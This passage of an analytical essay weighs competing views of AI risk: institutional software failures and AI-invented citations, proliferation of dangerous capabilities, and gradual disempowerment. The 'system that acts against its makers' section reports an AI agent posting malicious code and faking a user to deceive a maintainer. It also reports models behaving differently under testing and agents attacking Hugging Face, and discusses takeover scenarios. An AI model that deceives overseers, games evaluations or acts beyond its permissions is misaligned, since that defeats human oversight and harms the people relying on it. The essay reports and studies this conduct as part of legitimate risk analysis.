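Some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's rollout that it could produce false losses and gains. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as it reached their branches, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that it could make such errors. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, accepted in a statement that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

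In Australia, government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging was not a lawful basis for debts without a change in legislation. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, the politician Wilkie (2023) writes that he warned ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016, after hearing from frightened constituents. Whiteford published a warning in 2017. A tribunal also rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the government did not appeal those decisions to a level where a ruling would have been public, so each decision helped only the person who had brought the case, and the government kept sending debt letters to others.

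In 2017 the Dutch Ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the Tax Administration, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

Inquiries find such warnings partly because they look for them. A large department receives many complaints about software, most of them minor, and the accurate ones may stand out only afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of an official who dismissed one letter in the first few months, but a poor one for an institution that received the same complaint for ten years or had written advice from its own lawyers.

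The institutions also had reasons not to look for faults. The Australian government had introduced Robodebt as a budget measure, so admitting the fault meant giving up expected revenue. The Post Office would have had to reopen its own prosecutions. Another test would have changed little if the people responsible could ignore the result, as New York's transit authority did with its failed facial recognition pilot. Still, a department that has to publish its error rate before it sends any letters cannot keep the result among a few officials, and the Australian department's lawyers could have objected to Robodebt more easily if such a figure had existed. The case for testing is stronger in Michigan, where the agency seems to have let accusations go out without first finding out how many were true.

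### Invented cases in court

None of the four systems used generative AI, but courts now regularly receive material that it has invented. Robert reports that Charlotin's database of such cases had reached 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026. Its scope is narrower than many news reports imply. *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that the database generally includes a case only if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, and not if an opponent merely alleged it.

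Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Part of the early growth is due to Charlotin starting to collect cases only in April 2025.

The fall in quarterly totals during 2026 may be real, but the most recent figures are provisional. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November. Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must belong to earlier periods.

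Some of those responsible worked for the state. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-generated answer. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department's internal watchdog found that two department lawyers had broken professional rules by misusing AI, and that one of them had made false statements to a court about the misuse.

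A different kind of failure appears in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases affected by AI problems that year. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and asked it to write her victim statement to obtain the highest sentence and make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement like that. Checking citations would not have helped here, because the danger was that a judge might take the software's words for the mother's own.

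Invented citations are usually less harmful than a false Horizon shortfall, because an opponent or a judge can look up the case. The median financial penalty or fee award in the American lawyer cases Vaquill examined was $3,000. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But a search for fake citations finds only one kind of error. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI also makes arguments that quietly hurt the client. Nobody has an equivalent database of those arguments, and a tenant who loses her home because of a bad argument with genuine citations may never find out why.

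### Invented sources in government documents

Governments have published the same kind of error. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy on 26 April 2026, 16 days after its publication in the official gazette. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. The cabinet had already approved the draft for public comment, so several layers of government had handled it without anyone properly checking its references.

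In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services rewrote the conditions for teenage pregnancy prevention grants to require programmes to teach "body literacy". Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes the seven citations given for the idea. Two of the cited articles did not exist. Three other citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and the articles the department might have meant did not support its claims. Judge Christopher Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", although he did not establish how the department had produced them. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that he blocked the changes.

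The faulty citations appeared where the department badly needed evidence. By law, three quarters of the programme's money must go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has already shown to work, and the department conceded in its own notice that national standards for teaching body literacy hardly existed. A careful check would have found the faulty citations, but it would also have left the department without support for a policy it had already chosen, which is a reason to doubt that carelessness alone explains the case.

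The news site Rest of World collected several other examples, two of which concern the consulting firm Deloitte. One is a report on doctor and nurse shortages in Canada that attached real researchers' names to fake studies, as Paoli (2025) found in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*.

| Document | Faulty references | Who reported the fault | What followed |
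|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | At least 6 of 67 | A civil rights group and journalists | Minister withdrew it |
| US pregnancy prevention grant notices, 2026 | 5 of 7 on body literacy | A lawyer suing the department | Judge blocked the changes |
| Threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 | University researchers | Agency admitted the errors |
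| Deloitte report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | Several | Academics and a newspaper | Deloitte corrected it and refunded part of the fee |
| Deloitte health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | Several | A news outlet | Deloitte corrected it |

In every row of the table, outsiders reported the fault. They could do so because the documents were public and listed their sources, which anyone with a library catalogue could check. Under Robodebt, the government sent its calculations privately to people who often couldn't see how it had produced the number. Correction took weeks or months in the citation cases, years for Robodebt and two decades for Horizon. Part of that difference comes from how much the institutions stood to lose, but letting outsiders see the basis of a decision probably helped a great deal.

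### Failures without a failure rate

These cases were chosen because they failed, so, like the 283 incidents that Raji and colleagues collected, they cannot give a failure rate. Four disasters would be a failure rate of 10% if governments had run 40 comparable systems and 0.01% if they had run 40,000, and the histories of Horizon and Robodebt would be the same either way. Charlotin's count has the same problem. As Vaquill observes, nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI went unchallenged, and the number of such filings has probably grown quickly. If detected fabrications fell while filings rose, the rate of fabrication fell more sharply than the raw totals, provided that judges and opponents kept checking as carefully.

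The well-known cases can make failures look more severe and less common than they are. Parliaments set up inquiries when the victims are numerous and organised, so the cases that receive one are worse than the typical failure. Small failures that nobody investigates could outnumber the famous ones many times over. It took a group of 555 claimants to prove that Horizon was unreliable, and a person who receives one false bill for A$200 may just pay it.

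Error rates can be estimated for some of these systems. Michigan's figures imply that more than a third of one system's fraud accusations were false, which is enough to condemn that system regardless of how others performed. Estimating a rate for institutions in general would require choosing deployments before knowing how they turned out. An auditor could draw 100 systems at random from a government's full inventory and examine 50 decisions from each, including decisions that nobody had appealed. For courts, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of 1,000 filings, whether or not a judge had complained about them.

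## The argument that the spread of dangerous capabilities is the central risk

People who see the spread of dangerous capabilities as the central risk worry about harm that can occur without any institution deciding to adopt AI. Even a perfect audit of government software would miss somebody who downloads a model at home and uses it to attack a hospital's network. They argue that an attacker needs nobody's approval, that nobody can recall a copied model, and that some attacks would do more damage than a society could repair. Many add that a capable system may act against its makers' intentions wherever it runs. They conclude that control has to begin with who can build and obtain such systems.

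*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of the threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and they fear rival states, "rogue actors" such as terrorist groups and small pariah states, and AI systems that humans can no longer control. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argues more broadly in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, and that nuclear weapons are a rare partial exception.

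### Too many hands, or any hands at all

Some of these people fear that a dangerous tool will spread too widely, while others think the tool is dangerous even if only its developer ever has it.

An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths with an unrestricted model and succeed. Suppose also that the developer has a 5% chance of losing control of the model during training, before anyone else can use it.

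| People with unrestricted access | Chance that at least one causes a disaster | Chance that the developer loses control in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 5% |

Restricting access removes almost all of the danger in the middle column and none of the danger in the last one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways of losing control of AI, and nonproliferation helps mainly with the first. Someone might deliberately release an agent, a system that acts on its own, with instructions to survive and spread. Fewer people could do that if fewer had capable models. A developer could also lose control by accident while AI systems carry out AI research, or a society could hand over so many decisions to machines that it can no longer take them back.

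In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the blogger danielms (2026) worries only about frontier developers. The post argues that the urgent danger is AI that builds better AI, that open-weight models are not capable enough to do this, and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but someone who fears only loss of control could consistently accept it.

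### Attackers don't wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. But they concede in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption may therefore be reassuring about jobs, but it does not protect against misuse. Their case on misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

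Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who praised their original essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). Thompson agreed that much of the evidence fitted it, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He was less convinced about risk, because earlier technologies did not improve themselves. Cars, he wrote, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson also thinks AI is abnormal because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this can justify keeping a product off the market. Unexpected abilities do make preparation harder, because nobody can test a defence against an attack that nobody has thought of. But Kapoor and Narayanan complain, fairly, that he is vague about the restrictions.

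Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a lasting advantage against power grids and water systems. Operators of these systems often leave software flaws unrepaired for years, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. A water company that fixed 99% of 300 serious flaws would still have three. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

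Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that security researchers have long had free tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Even so, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet. This history is more encouraging for large software companies than for schools and hospitals, which Kapoor and Narayanan agree are poorly defended.

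Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved closer to the other side on hacking. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking and say that agents may soon make widespread attacks possible. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in real cyberattacks.

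### Where to stop a biological attack

Terrorists were interested in biological and chemical weapons before they had AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues use the attack to argue that a group with limited expertise can already do serious harm, and that a similar group guided by AI could do far worse.

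Kapoor and Narayanan answer in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker needs more than information. He must also obtain materials and equipment, and he needs practical skill that is hard to learn from instructions. Governments can intervene at those later steps, for example through better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

In the invented example, suppose a million people have the model but later checks stop 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed. The chance of disaster falls from 63% to about 1%, the same as if the model were restricted to 10,000 people. Doing both would reduce it to 0.01%. So the objection is good if the later checks are strong. But nobody knows that they would stop 99% of attempts, and a capable model might also help an attacker with the steps those checks depend on.

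The evidence on how much AI helps is incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that by early 2025 some models without safeguards outscored experts on many virology benchmarks. Like GPT-4's bar exam result, these scores are limited evidence, because written questions do not measure whether a model can get a novice through laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests did not show that the models would help, but the possible harm is so large that the uncertainty is a good reason for precautions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) reports that government evaluators in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible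 concern.

### Models that nobody can recall

The Australian government was able to shut down Robodebt, although it took more than four years to do so. A developer cannot shut down or correct a model once thousands of people have downloaded its trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model.

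Hendrycks and colleagues call a model released in this way "irreversibly proliferated". They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be much worse than letting a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to use a biological weapon. Anthropic has already withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release as too dangerous, apparently because of its skill at hacking (Thompson, 2026).

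The permanence of a leak matters less if defences improve. A leaked model may be very good at finding flaws in the software of 2026, but it loses much of its value to attackers once defenders fix those flaws. A leaked model that helps with pathogens would probably remain dangerous for longer than one that helps with hacking, except where the software never gets repaired, because immune systems are harder to update than software.

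Guarding a model's weights also does not stop the spread of what people learn from the model. Nielsen (2024) argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve and to damage it, in genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as in AI. If someone uses a model to discover something dangerous and publishes the result, others can use the discovery without having the model.

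### Harms too large to correct

New technologies often cause accidents before regulators catch up. Thompson gives meatpacking and coal mining as examples of this normal pattern. Learning from accidents harms people even when it works, as the postmasters' long wait for compensation shows, and it is a much worse policy when a single error could kill millions of people.

Pathogens are the clearest case because they reproduce. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster, and that the Black Death, which nobody designed, killed around half of Europe's population. A disease keeps spreading while researchers develop a treatment or vaccine. Damage to a power grid is easier to contain, but replacing the largest components can still take years.

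Some advocates extend this argument to the end of civilisation, which requires further evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the first failure from its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. Humanity could recover from an attack that started a pandemic and killed ten million people, but the prospect of such an attack is still a strong reason for prevention rather than compensating victims afterwards. The case for restricting dangerous capabilities therefore does not depend on extinction.

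### Can a model tell who is asking?

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example seems to show that safeguards inside a model can do little without context. Hendrycks and colleagues propose getting that context from the customer. Under "know-your-customer" rules, a virologist who has proved her identity and need could use capabilities that a new, anonymous user could not. The AI company could also cut off anyone who repeatedly tried to get round the safeguards.

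Vetting users works best where few people have a legitimate need for dangerous help. It would do little about phishing, since a company couldn't vet everyone who writes marketing emails. Requests to find software flaws are an intermediate case. An attacker and a defender may ask the same question, but the defender can often prove that she is responsible for the system.

Identity checks also depend on the company controlling access, because nobody asks for credentials when a person runs a downloaded copy on his own computer. So this reply to the objection about context is also an argument for nonproliferation, at least for models whose dangerous uses are serious enough to justify vetting.

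### A system that acts against its makers

Paul Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of an AI takeover, a danger that does not depend on terrorists. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the American military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview with Patel, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen.

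The argument begins with the difference between ability and aims. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, said being intelligent is very different from wanting what humans want. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, which a model can sometimes earn without doing what its developer meant. Christiano gave the example of an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It posted malicious code to complete its task, then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

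AI research done by AI could make such behaviour much harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take one year, and people would have a tenth of the usual time to notice each problem. They think loss of control is likely if anyone does this at full speed. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of AI reaching the threshold of self-improvement by 2028.

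Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Christiano's 10% is more than 30,000 times higher. His figure is a personal judgment, however, whereas the bomb's designers could calculate their risk from known physics. The comparison shows how much risk developers would be accepting if he is right, but it does not make his estimate more reliable.

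Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of risk speculative, but Christiano doubts there will be time for research to settle the matter. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He also warns that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a good test result is less informative. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

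Kapoor and Narayanan draw a more hopeful lesson from recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on the platform Hugging Face, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #78*. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, and people noticed them long before they could do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would identify the specific ways one could do great damage, such as hacking or biological weapons, and defend against each.

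That advice is useful for known dangers, but it doesn't address Thompson's worry about abilities nobody expects. The incidents are also a biased sample, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not be among them. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still see these incidents mainly as security failures, and expect more benefit from better controls on agents than from further work on their aims.

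### Who should be able to build capable systems

The advocates agree that control must start before institutions adopt a system, but they disagree about what to control. To keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards on models available to the public. They would let technology spread freely where it helps defenders more than attackers. They describe nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so on misuse the two sides differ mostly over how much time restrictions can provide and what drawbacks they have.

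Keeping advanced AI in very few hands would create another danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate every other state and make a dictatorship permanent. They propose deterrence, in which a state that raced for dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and governments cannot yet verify that others have stopped.

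Christiano wants developers to slow down now, mainly because theft could lead to loss of control. If a laboratory stopped work on a system because it was becoming dangerous, a rival could steal the system and carry on. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thinks both should stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which would take months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view.

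Hendrycks and colleagues would protect models against terrorists and insiders, but not against the most capable states. They argue that securing models against those states could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of research staff at most American AI companies. If they are right, the pause Christiano wants would have to last much longer than a year to make theft by China unlikely. If developers settle for the weaker protection, an American laboratory that stopped for safety reasons would still have to worry that China could continue with a stolen copy.

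## The argument that automation harms institutions even when it works

Some critics think automation can damage institutions even if every output is correct, every user is honest and every system does what its owner wants. They worry about what people stop doing once a machine does it for them.

### Tasks that computers ought not to have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early version of this argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He thought a computer should not judge people, even if it reached good verdicts, because it has not lived a human life. He therefore considered it the wrong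 question when John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer.

He objected to putting a computer in a role that depends on respect, understanding or love between people. He also objected to uses with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless they met a pressing need. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it easy for governments to listen to telephone calls.

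Accuracy tests can't answer the first objection. But the objection rests on a value that many people don't share, and its strength depends on the alternative. A patient who would otherwise wait six months for a therapist may reasonably prefer to use a program today.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a ban, in this case on agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits. Its argument is based mainly on errors, hijacking by attackers and misplaced trust, so more reliable and secure agents would weaken it but would not affect Weizenbaum's first objection.

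Weizenbaum also argued that computers had protected institutions from reform. American welfare administration had grown too large to run by hand, and one solution would have been to pass decisions to communities that knew the claimants, but computers let it stay centralised. Nobody can know whether reform would otherwise have followed, but working software can keep a bad procedure going. A program that applied the Dutch rule on reclaiming childcare benefit without error would have made that rule cheaper to enforce.

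Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, is more concerned with who makes these choices. In a November lecture, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as normal because it suggests that technology moves in a fixed direction called progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America. She says AI is a major problem for society whether or not it "works".

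Watters doesn't think AI works as advertised, which is hard to maintain about mathematics in late 2026. Her point about power doesn't depend on that claim, since a school that buys an excellent tutoring program still lets a company decide part of what its pupils learn. She admits that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and it probably is, because they also insist that people can control how AI enters society.

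### How people could lose influence without any system failing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and even a dictator has to avoid orders that his own police would refuse.

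If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions depend less on people, and people's deliberate control over them weakens too. Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue. A strike by half the workforce would cut its revenue by 40%. If wage taxes supplied only 10%, because most of the money came from taxing AI companies, the same strike would cut revenue by 5%. The workers would still have the right to strike, but the government would have much less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

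Competition makes automation hard to refuse. A company that has staff check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. If the state responded by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would rely for their living on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but can't change anything important. In the worst outcome, they can't afford land, energy or food, because machines can use those resources more profitably.

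Automation can harm an institution even if every deployment passes its tests. A benefits agency might replace its 20 caseworkers one at a time, each time testing the software on the agency's past cases and finding that it makes fewer mistakes than the person leaving. After all 20 replacements, the agency makes fewer errors than before, but nobody there has recently decided a claim, and nobody is left to object to an unlawful rule. The tests missed this loss because they measured only the accuracy of decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think whole societies could similarly drift away from human interests while each AI system meets its specification.

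Losing people who object could matter a great deal. Government lawyers questioned Robodebt before it began, and Sandra Palmen wrote her memo from inside the Dutch Tax Administration. But their superiors went ahead anyway, so having objectors inside the institution was not much protection.

Skill matters most when the software makes a mistake. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how automation bias can grow with each satisfactory result, and calls this build-up "calibration debt". Staff who have seen software get 999 cases in 1,000 right may be unable to recognise the one it gets wrong. This mechanism is plausible, but the article offers a framework rather than new measurements.

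There is also little evidence for the larger argument. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American output has stayed around 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but it doesn't establish how likely people are to lose influence or how fast it would happen.

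People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it. Citizens form movements, governments change course, and people act on expectations as well as events, as depositors do in a bank run. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that might restrain them. One small field has recently provided some evidence about which force is stronger.

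### What Lean checks

Mathematics is a test case because it has an unusually clear standard for a right answer. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write definitions, a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows logically from the definitions and axioms. If the kernel accepts a complete proof that adds no unproved assumptions, a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it. Engineers can use the same method to prove properties of software.

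Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one that people cared about. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who stated the theorem for natural numbers and forgot to exclude zero would have written something false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could disprove that statement in a line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but Fermat's theorem would still be true. This mistake is easy to notice, but if a theorem rests on hundreds of new definitions, an expert has to read them carefully to see whether they mean what mathematicians intend.

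Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish that the result is important, that its authors credited earlier work, or that anyone understands the proof. Finding a hard proof used to require understanding, so a correct paper was good evidence that its author could explain the idea, teach it and judge other people's work. The need for proofs therefore also produced people who understood mathematics, much as Kulveit and colleagues think governments' need for skilled workers led them to provide schools.

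### More papers than people can read

The link between proving a theorem and understanding it has weakened quickly. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where papers consist largely of proofs. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The organisers worry about the number and quality of papers, and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

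STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. In early November 2026, the conference's public list held 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members. If three members had to read each paper, a committee that size would now have about 50 papers per member, compared with about 24 at the old volume. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other conferences that cover theoretical computer science, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

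The new rules mostly concern things that a proof checker cannot settle. According to STOC's call for papers, all authors must be human, must give their names and may appear on at most five submissions. The committee will give substantial weight to clear exposition. Authors may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk explaining the work, and the conference treats a paper without one as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC could therefore reject a correct solution to an open problem because its author explained it badly.

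In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) raises a related difficulty for employers, asking whether departments that reward AI-assisted papers are rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. He quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and to examine more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, points out that many European employers and funders already judge people on a few chosen papers. She concedes that the practice is far from universal, but it suggests that universities can adapt without inventing a new system.

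AI may also change which problems people choose to work on. In June 2026 the mathematician John Baez encouraged colleagues to sign the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles. *The Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics* (Baez, 2026) quotes a warning that institutions may start to reward using AI for its own sake and working on the sorts of problems it can address. The field could then neglect more important questions even if every resulting theorem were true.

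The strain extends to arXiv, the website where researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap".

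Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily average rose by only about 1%, and STOC's requirement that authors submit their papers to arXiv by 2 November probably added some submissions, so the increase doesn't show that the cap failed. But the cap is easy to avoid. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person submitting, so members of a large group can take turns.

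Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the cap, moderators' time determines how much science enters the record each month, when the amount of science being done should. She has a point, since some of the extra papers are surely good, and a researcher who does three good studies in a month has to hold one back or find somebody else to submit it. She used the new way of working for her own post, having Claude organise her complaints into a draft that she then revised.

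Mathematics therefore supports both sides of the argument about disempowerment. People noticed the problem, debated it and changed the rules within months, as Jedlička would expect. But STOC also lets reviewers use AI to check correctness and earlier work, partly because there is so much to read. The field has therefore responded to automation in part by automating more, although people still make the decisions. Mathematics also has an advantage over most companies, because a conference can slow down without losing customers to a faster rival.

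### Can a broader review catch these harms?

People who favour testing before deployment can reasonably reply that an institution can ask whether the software is accurate and also what a job is for, which skills its staff would lose and who would have to do the extra work. STOC's recorded talk is a modest example, because it tests the author's understanding separately from the proof.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, turn some of these questions into a scoring system. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander. If automating a job would bring enough net benefit, the bank scores it from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing know-how, being less able to cope when software fails, conflicting with future regulation and losing trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them keeps a person involved. The formula for know-how is:

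risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how fully staff can write down what they know, and criticality is how much the role matters. A caseworker whose job scored 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 on the three inputs would have a risk score of 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.77, so the agency would keep her even if the software made fewer mistakes.

The system also assesses whole processes, because automating several steps that are each safe to automate alone can leave nobody who knows how to do the work. It warns once machines do 80% of a process, measured in working time. In the agency with 20 caseworkers, the warning would come with the sixteenth replacement if each did an equal share. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues cancel the warning if regulation requires a human at any step, even though that person may only rubber-stamp the output. They set the weights by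 agreement among the lab's own experts and tried the system on stylised jobs, so nobody yet knows whether it identifies the jobs that institutions would regret automating.

A review by one institution also misses effects outside it. A researcher who uses AI to write five papers may save time, learn something and harm nobody in her department, but her department's review would miss the work left to the committee members who must read all five. Similarly, a company's review would miss that automating its offices leaves the government slightly less dependent on taxes from wages. Somebody would have to measure such effects across a whole field or economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

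### When "correctness" covers everything

Broadening the review creates a problem for the claim that unchecked deployment is the central risk. Suppose an agency confirms that its software is accurate, but its staff lose their skills. A defender of the claim can say the agency should have checked for loss of skill. If it did, and citizens lost influence over the government instead, the defender can say it should have checked for that too. If every harm is proof of a missing check, nothing that happens could count against the claim. The advice to check deployments also becomes empty, because telling an agency to check for everything is little better than telling it to do no harm.

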